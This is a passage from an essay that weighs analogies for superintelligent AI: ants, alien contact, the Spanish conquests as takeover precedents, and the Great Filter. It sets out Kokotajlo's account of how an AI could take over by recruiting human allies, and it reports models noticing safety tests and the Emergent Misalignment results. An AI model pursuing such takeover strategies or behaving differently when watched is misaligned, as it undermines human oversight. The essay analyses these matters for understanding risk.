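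The humans presumably spend much of the three days on things they can't speed up, such as laboratory work and waiting for the post. They also learn far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had. A fast mind can analyse results quickly, but it still has to wait for the result if nobody has done the relevant experiment.

### What could a mind learn from a falling apple?

Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion from the story. He claims that a "Bayesian superintelligence" would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third webcam frame of a falling apple. Such a machine would adjust its confidence in every hypothesis as the evidence requires, and Yudkowsky allows that it might consider Newton's theory more likely at that stage.

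The claim rests on an argument about information. One binary digit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. Twenty digits could therefore narrow a million equally likely hypotheses down to about one, and a single photograph contains millions of digits. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and favours the simpler ones. The basic equations of physics are short, so it would favour them over more complicated alternatives. No real computer can carry out the method, but it shows how much a perfect reasoner could learn from the evidence, and human scientists learn far less.

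In 2023 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal published a detailed criticism, arguing that each new frame would add less information than the first few. From those few, a superintelligence might well infer that objects exist in three dimensions and that the apple is accelerating. But many of the digits in a picture repeat information in other digits, and some are irrelevant to the question. A picture with many pixels can therefore contain very little useful information, as when a 400-megapixel camera takes a picture in a dark room with the lens cap on.

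The acceleration of one apple also can't show that masses attract each other, which is the central idea in Newton's theory of gravity. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other. If each has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, they attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times that force. In ten seconds, the attraction between the apples would move each one about a billionth of a metre. The essay gives a distance more than ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but no webcam could detect either distance.

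The machine could explain the fall by the attraction of masses only if it assumed an unseen object around 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. Simpler explanations would be that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is in a spaceship that is speeding up. Telling Newton's theory from Einstein's is even harder, and took very precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing close to the sun.

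At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass were computer-generated. The software that made them contained neither theory of gravity, so no amount of intelligence could have found either one in the pictures.

How damaging this objection is depends on how one reads Yudkowsky's claim. The essay takes him to mean that the machine would consider general relativity fairly likely, a claim that seems wrong. He may have meant only that the theory would be among the possibilities the machine considered. That is easier to defend, since the machine could invent the necessary mathematics itself. The spaceship also helps his case a little, because Einstein began developing general relativity from the thought that gravity and acceleration feel the same inside a closed room. But as titotal points out, a theory that is only one of countless possibilities is of little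 practical use. The machine would need to run experiments to choose between them.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, another response to the apple claim, argues that a mind has to build knowledge step by step, and can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from somewhere else. A real AI system would have a great deal to reuse, including most of what people have published. The essay on the apple concedes that no real system would be anywhere near as restricted as one that sees only two pictures. So the criticism refutes a claim about pure thought, but does little to reassure anyone who fears an AI that can read quickly and run experiments.

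### Tasks on which intelligence runs out

Some tasks leave little room for any mind to outdo people. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) describe tasks so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks so hard that no mind could do them well. Their examples of the second kind involve chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially.

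Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. A mind that measured the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would gain only about 20 days of useful prediction, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement would gain another 20 days. Weather forecasts currently become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Better instruments and computers can extend this, but eventually the remaining uncertainty comes from the behaviour of atoms, and no measurement can remove it.

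Human brains may also be partly chaotic. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, although Heninger and Johnson say nobody knows how far this affects the whole brain. If some human behaviour is impossible to predict, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a particular person. The aliens in Yudkowsky's story might then have been harder to persuade than he supposes.

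However, a superintelligence may not need precise control. A casino can't predict where the ball will land on any one roulette spin, but it still makes money. Heninger and Johnson note that a chaotic system's statistics are often predictable even when its exact path isn't. A machine that dealt with millions of people could fail to predict most of them and still find enough who would do as it asked.

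## Aliens who announce their arrival, and the conquests used as precedent

In another comparison, aliens announce their arrival years ahead, unlike Kaku's road builders, who give the ants no warning. Writers use the comparison to ask why people aren't getting ready.

### The message from space

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek gave the best-known version in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2014 article in the *Independent*. They imagined a superior alien civilisation sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades. People would probably not reply "call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", they wrote, but the world was treating AI in roughly this way. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks.

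Russell later turned the message into an email. In *Human Compatible*, as Time retells it, the aliens warn that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

Others have imagined an earlier arrival. Fortune (2023) quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who imagined an alien species coming in five years. He said people would be terrified even if the aliens might be nice and cure cancer, because they would take away human control of the world. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in The Spectator's *'We may be history'* (2023) that it was as if aliens had already landed and people hadn't quite noticed, because the aliens spoke such good English. According to *Why the "Godfather of AI" Fears His Own Creation* (2025), he later said the whole world would unite to prepare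 if it knew that a fleet of far more intelligent aliens would arrive in ten years. "Well, that's what we have," he said, except that people are building the aliens.

All these versions are about how people respond to a warning, not what the visitors will do. Anyone who would prepare for the aliens would presumably do so because the visitors would be more capable than people, nobody would know what they wanted, and some mistakes would be impossible to undo. If those reasons also apply to superintelligent machines, it is inconsistent to prepare for the aliens but not for the machines.

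The message establishes that the aliens are coming, but whether superintelligent AI will arrive is still an open question. The argument can survive this difference, because people often prepare for things that probably won't happen. In February 2025, astronomers briefly put the chance that an asteroid about 60 metres across would hit the Earth in 2032 at around 3 per cent. At worst, it could have wrecked a city. Space agencies coordinated their observations and arranged time on the James Webb Space Telescope, but before the end of the month better data from other telescopes had all but ruled out an impact. However, the 3 per cent estimate was based on measurements of an orbit, and forecasts about superintelligence have no equally solid basis.

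The comparison also assumes that the arrivals will have purposes of their own, which Ngo treats as a separate premise that needs defending. And it assumes that people would prepare if they received such a message, which they might not. In 1852 the Dutch warned the Japanese government that an American naval squadron was coming to demand access to Japan's ports. The government did very little. Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with his warships in July 1853, delivered a letter and promised to return for the answer. Officials then hurried to build gun batteries in the bay and lifted their ban on building large ships. Perry was back within eight months, and they signed a treaty. If anything, this makes the aliens a better comparison, since it suggests that people can receive a clear warning and still leave preparation too late.

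The 2014 complaint about research is now dated. Britain set up a government AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the leading AI companies employ their own safety researchers. Someone could still think this is far too little, but we can't use the comparison with aliens to work out how much would be enough, because nobody knows how much people would spend preparing for aliens either.

### How AI differs from an approaching fleet

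The aliens' character and goals are already settled when they send their message, but developers are still making the machines. Carlsmith thought this was the most important difference in the comparison with chimpanzees, and Hinton's own proposals depend on it. *Are we creating alien beings?*, Digital Watch's report of a session with Hinton, records that he called for international institutes to work on training benevolent AI systems.

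AI systems also learn from vast amounts of human writing, whereas real aliens might be nearly unintelligible. In *Stranger danger* (2017), Hickman and Boatright expect language to be the hardest part of a first contact by radio. Two civilisations could probably exchange mathematics, and perhaps pictures, but the meaning of ordinary words depends on a shared way of life, which they would not have. A chatbot can already discuss promises, grief and tax law. This makes it easier to tell a machine what people want, but it would also let a machine with bad intentions lie to people and flatter them, which aliens would struggle to do.

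People can test an AI system before they release it, which they could not do with the crew of a distant alien fleet. They can put thousands of copies in situations that would tempt a dishonest system to cheat, and look for patterns in its internal calculations. The tests are imperfect, partly because a system may notice them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during safety tests that someone seemed to be testing it. Good behaviour in such a test may show only how a system behaves when it suspects that people are watching.

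Unlike an alien fleet already on its way, more capable machines will arrive only if people keep building them, so people could in principle delay them until they are ready. But a delay may be harder to agree on than a defence against aliens. Almost everyone would want to stop an invasion fleet, because nobody on Earth makes money from one. AI companies, however, earn money from each improvement, and governments worry that a rival country will get ahead. Hinton leaves out these incentives when he describes a world united by fear.

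These differences make the danger look more manageable, but they also give people more reason to prepare, because people can influence what arrives.

### Grown rather than designed

Yudkowsky and Soares think the phrase "we build AI" exaggerates how much control people have. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted.

A developer starts with a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers, initially random. The network receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. A training program then nudges every number in the direction that would have made the correct word more probable, and repeats this over trillions of words. In later rounds, it strengthens whatever produced answers that people liked or solutions that passed a check. Engineers write the training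 program, but they don't choose the numbers, and nobody can tell from them what the finished system will try to do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to parents who know every letter of their baby's DNA but can't tell from it how the child will behave.

They expect a system grown like this to end up with strange drives. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who sought out energy-rich foods, and their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Someone who had watched those ancestors for a million years would hardly have predicted sucralose. Training could likewise give a machine drives that lead to good behaviour during training but quite different behaviour once the machine has more options. They think learning from human writing offers little protection, because a system can predict what people will say without thinking or feeling as they do, just as a sober actor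 can convincingly play a drunk.

In a review he published that September, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that evolution was not trying to make people want any particular thing, whereas AI developers are trying to give their systems particular goals. Developers can watch a system in many different environments, including ones they chose to provoke bad behaviour. They can correct it in small steps, look inside it to some extent, and avoid rewarding a desire for power. MacAskill also thought the book moved too quickly from imperfect goals to catastrophic ones, since a machine could have slightly different goals from people without wanting to overthrow them.

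An experiment from the same year offers some evidence for each side. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, its answers sometimes included the claim that AI should enslave humans. On a set of questions the researchers had selected, about a fifth of its answers were of this kind. The effect disappeared when they changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security.

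Nobody designed this behaviour, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers have little control over their models, but it fits less well with their prediction of alien drives. The model seems to have inferred a bad character from the hidden flaws and acted out the rest of it. It could have learned about AIs that want to enslave humanity from many human stories. The experiment can't show what a much more capable system would want, but it suggests that human writing shapes a model's drives as well as how it talks.

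### Columbus and the people of Hispaniola

Nobody has seen people meet aliens or machines with their own goals, so writers turn to meetings between human societies. In 2010 Hawking said that a visit from aliens would probably go much as Columbus's landing in America had gone for Native Americans. Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, cites this alongside Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. He notes that the two statements, if taken seriously, could imply that people should neither look for advanced aliens nor try to build superior machines.

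AI had come up in discussions of extraterrestrial intelligence before. *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau, 2024) describes how, one afternoon in 1971 at the first US–Soviet conference on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), the participants, mostly astronomers, discussed whether AI might revolutionise or destroy the world.

Hawking was right about the outcome of Columbus's voyages. The demographer Massimo Livi Bacci estimates that 200,000 to 300,000 people lived on Hispaniola when Columbus founded his first settlement there. In 1514 Spanish officials counted about 26,000. Smallpox can't explain this decline, because it reached the island only at the end of 1518. Other diseases may have contributed, but Livi Bacci puts much of the blame on the search for gold, which took people away from their fields and families. The population collapsed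 even though the settlers needed the islanders as workers.

### Three conquests by small forces

Columbus's landing shows that contact can end terribly. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked how a small force can win. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), he offers three conquerors of the early sixteenth century as counterexamples to the argument that a new AI system, starting out in a laboratory with hardly any money or equipment, could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined. He says he is not a historian, and his figures for Europeans and allies come mainly from Wikipedia.

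| | Mexico, 1519–21 | Peru, from 1532 | Indian Ocean, 1506–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
| Europeans | About 500 at first, about 1,000 at the last siege | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 at the last siege | Inca factions and peoples under Inca rule | Local rulers and their troops |
| Disease | Smallpox from 1520 | An epidemic before the Spaniards came | No help to the Portuguese |
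| Technology | Steel, horses, a few cannon | Steel, horses, a few guns | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannon |

On his way inland, Cortés fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, let him into Tenochtitlan, a capital of more than 200,000 people, where Cortés took him hostage. In 1520 the inhabitants drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and came back the next year with an army in which at most about one soldier in a hundred was Spanish.

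Pizarro arrived in Peru just after Atahualpa had beaten his brother in a war over the Inca throne. He invited Atahualpa to a meeting, attacked his mostly unarmed attendants, and took him hostage while his army of tens of thousands camped nearby. Pizarro later ruled through puppet Inca rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped, raised a rebellion and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital, Cuzco.

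Kokotajlo doubts that better equipment explains all this. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons and the training to use them, then left. He guesses that the Spaniards' other advantage was their experience with unfamiliar peoples, from which they had learned whom to befriend and which promises they could break. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described a takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. He could therefore imagine an AI system starting as an adviser to one human faction and ending up as its ruler.

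Historians agree with him about the allies. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall rejects the idea that the Spaniards won because they were superior. He puts more weight on disease, divisions among the local peoples and steel weapons, especially swords, and thinks the expeditions would probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing. He also denies that Cortés was an exceptional genius. Spaniards in the Caribbean had already learned to find an interpreter, recruit local allies and seize the ruler, which fits Kokotajlo's guess about experience. Reviewing the book, Publishers Weekly describes the conquest in Restall's account as in many respects a civil war between natives.

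The Tlaxcalans saw the war of 1521 as a chance to defeat an old enemy with Spanish help. They got privileges under Spanish rule that their neighbours didn't, but they had helped to bring everyone, including themselves, under that rule. This is perhaps the most useful part of the story for thinking about AI, because people may give a powerful system money, weapons or authority in order to beat other people. A system with such allies would not have to fight humanity as a whole.

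Even the Spaniards' technology depended on allies. Cortés took Tenochtitlan, which stood on an island in a lake, with the help of 13 small ships whose timbers Tlaxcalan porters had carried over the mountains. Many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for the Aztecs' quilted cotton, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

### How much did disease matter?

Some of Kokotajlo's readers objected that disease was the main reason the conquerors won. He replied that smallpox struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that a huge army still had to fight its way into Tenochtitlan.

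The timing supports a middle position, that disease weakened and divided both empires but someone still had to exploit the opportunity. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520, after the Spaniards had fled and before they returned. It killed Moctezuma's successor, who had ruled for about 80 days. Many of the Spaniards had survived the disease as children, so it harmed them less than it harmed their allies or the Aztecs. When rulers of allied towns died, Cortés could influence who replaced them. Even so, the siege of Tenochtitlan lasted nearly three months. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the emperor whose death led to the civil war.

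Disease probably mattered more afterwards. The population of central Mexico fell by perhaps 90 per cent over the next century, and the survivors had little chance of driving the Spaniards out. Even so, the conquests took longer than the famous dates suggest. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572, forty years after Pizarro seized Atahualpa.

Albuquerque's career is Kokotajlo's best reply to the objection about disease, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean already had smallpox. They also had gunpowder, and sometimes more cannon than Albuquerque did. But Kokotajlo overstates Albuquerque's success when he says that the plan to seize the strategic ports was complete by 1513. Albuquerque took Goa in 1510, lost it and took it again. He captured Malacca in 1511 and secured Hormuz only in 1515. Attacks on Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513 failed. Aden guards the entrance to the Red Sea, so merchants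 could go on shipping spices to Egypt. A small force with somewhat better ships took several rich ports, which is impressive, but it did not conquer the empires behind them.

### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipated the charge that he had picked his cases to suit his conclusion. He replied that Mexico and Peru were the two largest empires in the Americas, so he had not left out any failed Spanish conquest of a comparable empire. This reply does not cover attempts on smaller or better defended places. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four came back. Ming dynasty fleets defeated the Portuguese off the coast of China in 1521 and 1522. The Mapuche of southern Chile kept most of their land throughout Spanish rule.

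In *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006), the anthropologist Kathryn Denning points out that SETI scientists are more likely than scholars of human societies to reason from a single culture instead of comparing many. The same warning applies to reasoning from a few conquests. A proper survey would list all the small expeditions and identify what the successful ones had in common. I don't know of one good enough to give a probability. The failures above suggest that modest advantages worked best against an empire that was divided or had a single ruler to capture. The Portuguese had neither opening against the Ming navy, and the Mapuche had no capital to seize.

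Kokotajlo claims only that such takeovers are "occasionally possible". The failed conquests do not contradict this, and one success is enough to refute the idea that a conqueror must start with more power than everyone else combined.

### Conquest without greater intelligence

In the 1540s the scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda defended the conquest by claiming that Native Americans were as inferior to Spaniards as children are to adults, and almost as inferior as apes are to men. Restall calls his last chapter "Apes and men: the myth of superiority". The conquerors were not more intelligent than the people they defeated. Pizarro couldn't read, and the Incas governed one of the largest empires of the time. Tenochtitlan was bigger than almost any city in Europe. Manco Inca's soldiers learned to trap Spanish horsemen in narrow gorges within a few years of first seeing a horse.

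This makes the precedent more worrying in one respect, because if people with ordinary human minds could take over an empire from a tiny base, a machine might do it without being nearly as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. Better strategy, a few useful technologies and a divided opponent might be enough. A machine's advantage could also last longer than the Spaniards' did. People who lack experience can gain it, as Manco's soldiers did, but they might never catch up with a mind that learns faster than they do.

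Conquests between equally intelligent peoples are no evidence that intelligence brings control, which is the premise the gorilla argument needs. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might do for an AI system what experience did for the Spaniards. That is plausible, but his three cases can't test it, because intelligence didn't differ between the sides. The Spaniards also arrived with bodies, swords and a kingdom that could send more men. An AI system would have to get the equivalents from people, at least at first. The simulated people in *That Alien Message* have the same problem, and Yudkowsky solves it by giving them an alien who does what they ask.

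The conquests are also better evidence of domination than of extermination. Spaniards wanted labour and tribute, so they often left local nobles in charge and did not want their workers to die. A superintelligence with robots would lack even this reason to keep people alive.

### Denning's objection to contact analogies

In a later paper, *Impossible Predictions of the Unprecedented* (2013), Denning thinks comparisons between alien contact and the arrival of Columbus, Cortés or Captain Cook are probably useless. Popular histories of these events are biased, because for centuries European scholars knew little about the societies of the Americas and often dismissed them. Hawking's remark leaves out the epidemics, which she believes caused the Old World's victory over the New. The history of Hispaniola suggests that she overstates their role, but she is right that a writer who mistakes the cause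 of a conquest will draw the wrong lesson about aliens.

Denning also worries about how the comparison affects living people. Casting the Aztecs as humanity and Cortés as the superior alien repeats the idea that the Spaniards were a more advanced kind of being. History also offers so many encounters that writers can choose one that suits them. Denning cites Michael Michaud, who observed that optimists and pessimists about alien contact each pick the examples that support their side.

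In *The Societal Impact of Extraterrestrial Life*, another chapter of the same volume, the historian Steven Dick replies that nobody serious uses these comparisons to predict anything. They help people lay out possible scenarios, which he thinks is better than saying that nobody knows. According to NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication*, a group of historians and other scholars who advised the agency similarly recommended treating historical analogies as rough guides. They also preferred cases in which ideas passed between cultures to cases of physical contact, since a radio signal is much more likely than a landing. This advice is less helpful for AI, because the machines will be on Earth.

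Hickman and Boatright are harsher, accusing Denning of playing down the suffering by stressing the mixed societies that came out of it. They remark that no Tasmanians are left to dispute her. In fact, thousands of living Tasmanians have Aboriginal ancestors, and Denning says in the 2013 paper that contact decimated the nations of the Americas. But Hickman and Boatright concede a good deal to her. Their examples include people who wiped out mammoth-sized animals and rats that displaced other rats, and they found no case of two unrelated species that both had human-level intelligence.

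Denning distinguishes analogies that can eventually be checked from those that can't. Astrobiologists study deserts on Earth until a spacecraft reaches Mars, and then they study Mars. Archaeologists who want to know how people thought 30,000 years ago will never be able to check, so their comparisons can grow more elaborate without getting closer to the truth. She suspects that speculation about aliens may have the same problem. Analogies about AI can be partly checked, because although nobody can examine a superintelligence yet, researchers can already test whether existing systems deceive people, recruit allies or set one group against another. Cortés's career is a reasonable source of ideas for such tests.

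## The Great Filter argument

Denning's worry about untestable speculation applies less to Hanson's argument for a Great Filter, which starts from the observation that nobody has found any trace of aliens. The argument uses whatever happened to life on other planets as an analogy for the future of humanity. If many civilisations have reached our stage and none has got much further, ours will probably fail too. But we can infer hardly anything about our prospects from the lack of alien traces if ours is the first civilisation to get this far.

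### From a silent sky to a filter

Hanson begins by observing that life on Earth tends to fill every niche it can reach. A few colonists and their descendants can fill a new niche while most of their species stays where it is. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, Europeans went exploring instead. Hanson therefore expects some of our descendants to settle other planets, and then other stars, even if most would rather stay at home.

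He also thinks they could do it. In 1998 he judged that a rich enough society could almost build slow, self-sufficient starships already, and that very small self-copying machines might make the trip within a few centuries. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) imagines a probe that lands on a planet or asteroid, builds copies of itself from local materials and sends them onwards. Such probes could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, though they might need twenty million at a hundredth. Both periods are very short compared with the billions of years the galaxy has existed.

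An expansion like this ought to be visible. Hanson expects colonists to turn asteroids into solar collectors, and to enclose stars or take them apart. Even a small amount of nuclear waste dropped into a star would change its spectrum. But Jupiter and the asteroid belt are intact, and astronomers have been very successful at explaining stars and galaxies as ordinary dead matter. Hanson concludes that nobody in the part of the universe we can see, which contains about a billion trillion stars, has started a lasting expansion. So at least one step on the way must be extremely improbable. He gives an incomplete list:

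1. The right star system
2. Something that reproduces, such as the molecule RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Where we are now
9. An explosion of colonisation

The filter is early if the improbable steps come before item 8, and late if they come between items 8 and 9.

To explain the silence, a late filter would have to stop nearly every civilisation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, point out that even if 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves, this would explain little, because the other 1 per cent could still spread. Bostrom considers asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes unlikely filters because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. Collapses like Rome's are no better as an explanation, because a civilisation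 that failed a thousand times before succeeding could still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago. AI is a candidate for what Bostrom thinks is the most likely kind of late filter, a technology that almost every civilisation discovers and almost none survives.

A late filter doesn't have to kill anyone. Hanson considers that interstellar travel may be much harder than it looks, perhaps because the space between stars is unexpectedly harsh. Civilisations might then live for a very long time around their own stars without our noticing. Bostrom is reluctant to call a technology impossible unless it conflicts with a hard physical limit, but this is one of the few late filters that humanity could survive.

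*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox (2009)* disputes the claim that life will keep spreading. Exponential growth may be unsustainable for intelligent civilisations, in which case our failure to see any doesn't show that none exist. This is a good objection to fast growth, but filling a galaxy doesn't require fast growth. If every colony founded one more every 100,000 years, the number of colonies would double 37 times in 3.7 million years, enough for one at each of 100 billion stars. That is a growth rate of less than 0.001 per cent a year. Distance would slow this down, but there are billions of years to spare. Bostrom adds that one expanding civilisation would be enough to fill the galaxy, whatever the others preferred.

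### What astronomers have ruled out

The lack of radio signals is the weakest part of the evidence. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that someone with equipment like ours could detect humanity's typical radio emissions from about 60 light years away, a tiny fraction of the distance across the galaxy. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) states that most people who search for signals aren't puzzled by finding none, because they have searched so little. The astronomer Jason Wright, a member of that team, had earlier compared the amount searched to a small swimming pool's worth of water from all the Earth's oceans.

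Searches for large-scale engineering matter more to Hanson's argument. A Dyson sphere, the shell of energy collectors that Yudkowsky imagined around the Sun, would absorb starlight and re-emit the energy as infrared. Ellery (2025) reports in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that searches with two infrared space telescopes found no such spheres, but warns that the dust around young stars and red giants looks much like one.

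In 2024 the astronomers of Project Hephaistos published a larger search, covering about five million stars. They found seven candidates, all small red stars that emit more infrared than the astronomers could easily explain. Another team soon found radio sources very close in the sky to three of the seven, and suggested that dusty galaxies far behind the stars were producing the extra infrared. The project had looked for spheres that block at least a tenth of a star's light, so it would probably have missed a thinner swarm of collectors.

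In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2015), Roger Griffith and colleagues searched about 100,000 galaxies for the waste heat that large numbers of Dyson spheres would give off. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the search showed that no civilisation in these galaxies was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight, and that only a small subset of the galaxies could contain one using more than half. This rules out civilisations that have enclosed nearly every star in their galaxy. It does not rule out civilisations that have enclosed one star in ten, which in a galaxy like ours would mean about ten billion Dyson spheres.

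*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that civilisations using the energy of whole galaxies are rare or absent, but argues that machines could still be spreading quietly. Ellery likewise thinks it would be hard to tell an asteroid mined by probes from an untouched one. He suggests looking on the Moon for unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, which old nuclear reactors might have left behind. These searches are sensible and would be cheap compared with the importance of the answer. But quiet expansion explains the silence only if nearly every expanding civilisation stays quiet. Hanson's objection to the "common zoo" applies here too, because a group that used more of the energy around it would tend to outgrow the others.

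### Why fossils on Mars would be bad news

If the sky really is empty, we can infer roughly how large the whole filter is, but not where it lies. The easier the past steps were, the harder the remaining ones must be. Hanson therefore regards evidence of extraterrestrials as valuable but probably bad news, and Bostrom hopes that space probes will find Mars sterile. If life had started independently on two planets of one solar system, it would presumably have started on millions of others in the galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the filter.

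Suppose someone gives a 60 per cent chance to a filter at the origin of life, 30 per cent to one at a later step in our past, such as the emergence of complex cells, and 10 per cent to one in our future. Finding microbes that arose independently on Mars would nearly eliminate the first possibility. If such microbes were equally likely under the other two, those would keep their ratio of three to one, and the chance of a future filter would rise from 10 to 25 per cent. Finding the fossil skeleton of a Martian animal would also eliminate most of the second possibility, making a future filter by far the most likely. This is why Bostrom says that a more complex fossil would be worse news.

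The fact that life arose on Earth doesn't show that it is common. Bostrom points out that anyone who asks how common life is lives on a planet where intelligent life arose, whether this happens on one planet in ten or one in a trillion. Finding life on Mars would be evidence that life is common, because our existence doesn't depend on life having arisen there.

The life discovered would have to have arisen independently of life on Earth. Meteorites have carried rock from Mars to Earth, and as Hanson notes, we would learn little about the origin of life if one planet had seeded the other. He was writing soon after a team announced possible fossils in a Martian meteorite. Most researchers now think those features formed without life. In September 2025, scientists working with NASA's Perseverance rover reported minerals in a Martian mudstone that microbes could have produced. They had not ruled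 out a chemical explanation, and settling the question would probably require studying the rock in a laboratory on Earth. If microbes produced the minerals, scientists would then need to find out whether those microbes were related to life on Earth.

Hanson suggests that people might try harder to avoid nuclear war and ecological collapse if they learned that the filter was probably ahead. They might also spend more on sealed habitats like Biosphere 2 in Arizona, where some people could survive a disaster.

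### Five locks and the time that evolution took

If the filter is early, our ancestors got through at least one step that almost never happens. Hanson uses an example with locks to explain why we can't identify such a step by looking for the one that took longest.

Someone has one hour to open five combination locks, one after another, by trying numbers at random. The locks have between one and five dials, so each takes ten times as long to open, on average, as the one before. The last should take 100 hours. Only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds in opening all five in time. Hanson worked out how long each lock takes in those rare successes:

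| Lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time among successes (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |

When all the locks open within the hour, the easy ones take about their usual time. The two hardest take an average of 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times as hard as the other, and an average of 0.24 hours remains at the end. A lock that should take 100 hours will almost certainly not open within the hour, but it is about as likely to open in the first minute as in the last. If it does open, the time it took reflects the deadline rather than the difficulty of the lock.

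In evolution, the locks correspond to hard steps, transitions whose expected waiting time is longer than the time a planet stays habitable. Let *T* be the time available, *E* the time that the easy steps take, and *n* the number of hard steps. On planets where everything succeeds, each hard step takes an average of

(*T* − *E*) / (*n* + 1)

and the same amount of time is left over at the end. The chance that all the steps succeed in time rises in proportion to *T*ⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance.

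The formula gives a rough estimate of how many hard steps there have been on Earth. In 1998 Hanson found gaps of very roughly 0.3 billion years between major changes in the history of life, and guessed that there had been seven to nine hard steps. He predicted that the Earth would stay habitable for about another 0.3 billion years. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses a later estimate that the Earth will stay habitable for complex life for another 1.1 billion years, which by itself suggests about four hard steps. Life seems to have started within about 0.4 billion years of the Earth becoming habitable, which suggests 12 or 13. The paper uses a middle estimate of at least six. The exact number deserves little weight, because the estimates from these two periods differ by a factor of three.

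### How eleven steps make a filter

Hanson's calculations imply that no more than about one star in 10²² can have started a visible expansion. Several moderately improbable steps could together make it that rare. He counts eleven: nine hard biological steps, having the right kind of star system, and humanity not soon destroying itself or permanently banning colonisation. If each reduces the odds by a factor of 100, together they reduce them by a factor of 100¹¹, or 10²².

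For a hard step, Hanson takes a factor of 100 to mean an expected wait of 30 billion years, a hundred times the 0.3 billion that each step seems to have taken. This slightly overstates how strong a filter such waits would create. Nine steps are more likely to all happen if they can share about three billion years in any proportions than if each must happen within its own 0.3 billion. To produce the same overall odds, each step would need an expected wait of about 70 billion years. This correction hardly matters to the argument, since nobody knows the true waiting times to within many factors of ten.

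The filter need not be spread evenly across the steps. If humanity were certain to survive and expand, the other ten steps would need to average a factor of about 160 instead of 100. If the past steps were all easy, the last would have to account for nearly all of the filter. The arithmetic allows the whole filter to lie in the past, and Hanson thinks most of it probably lies in the evolution of life and intelligence.

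### Did evolution need any hard steps?

The idea of hard steps comes from the physicist Brandon Carter, who noticed in 1983 that people appeared about halfway through the Sun's lifetime of ten billion years. Evolution and the burning of stars are unrelated, so he saw no reason for them to take similar lengths of time. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster, we should have appeared when the Sun was younger. If it usually took far longer than stars last, the rare successes would tend to come fairly late. Carter preferred the second explanation and proposed one or two hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) later raised the estimate, partly because the Earth will probably become uninhabitable long before the Sun burns out, so we arrived later in the available time than Carter had thought.

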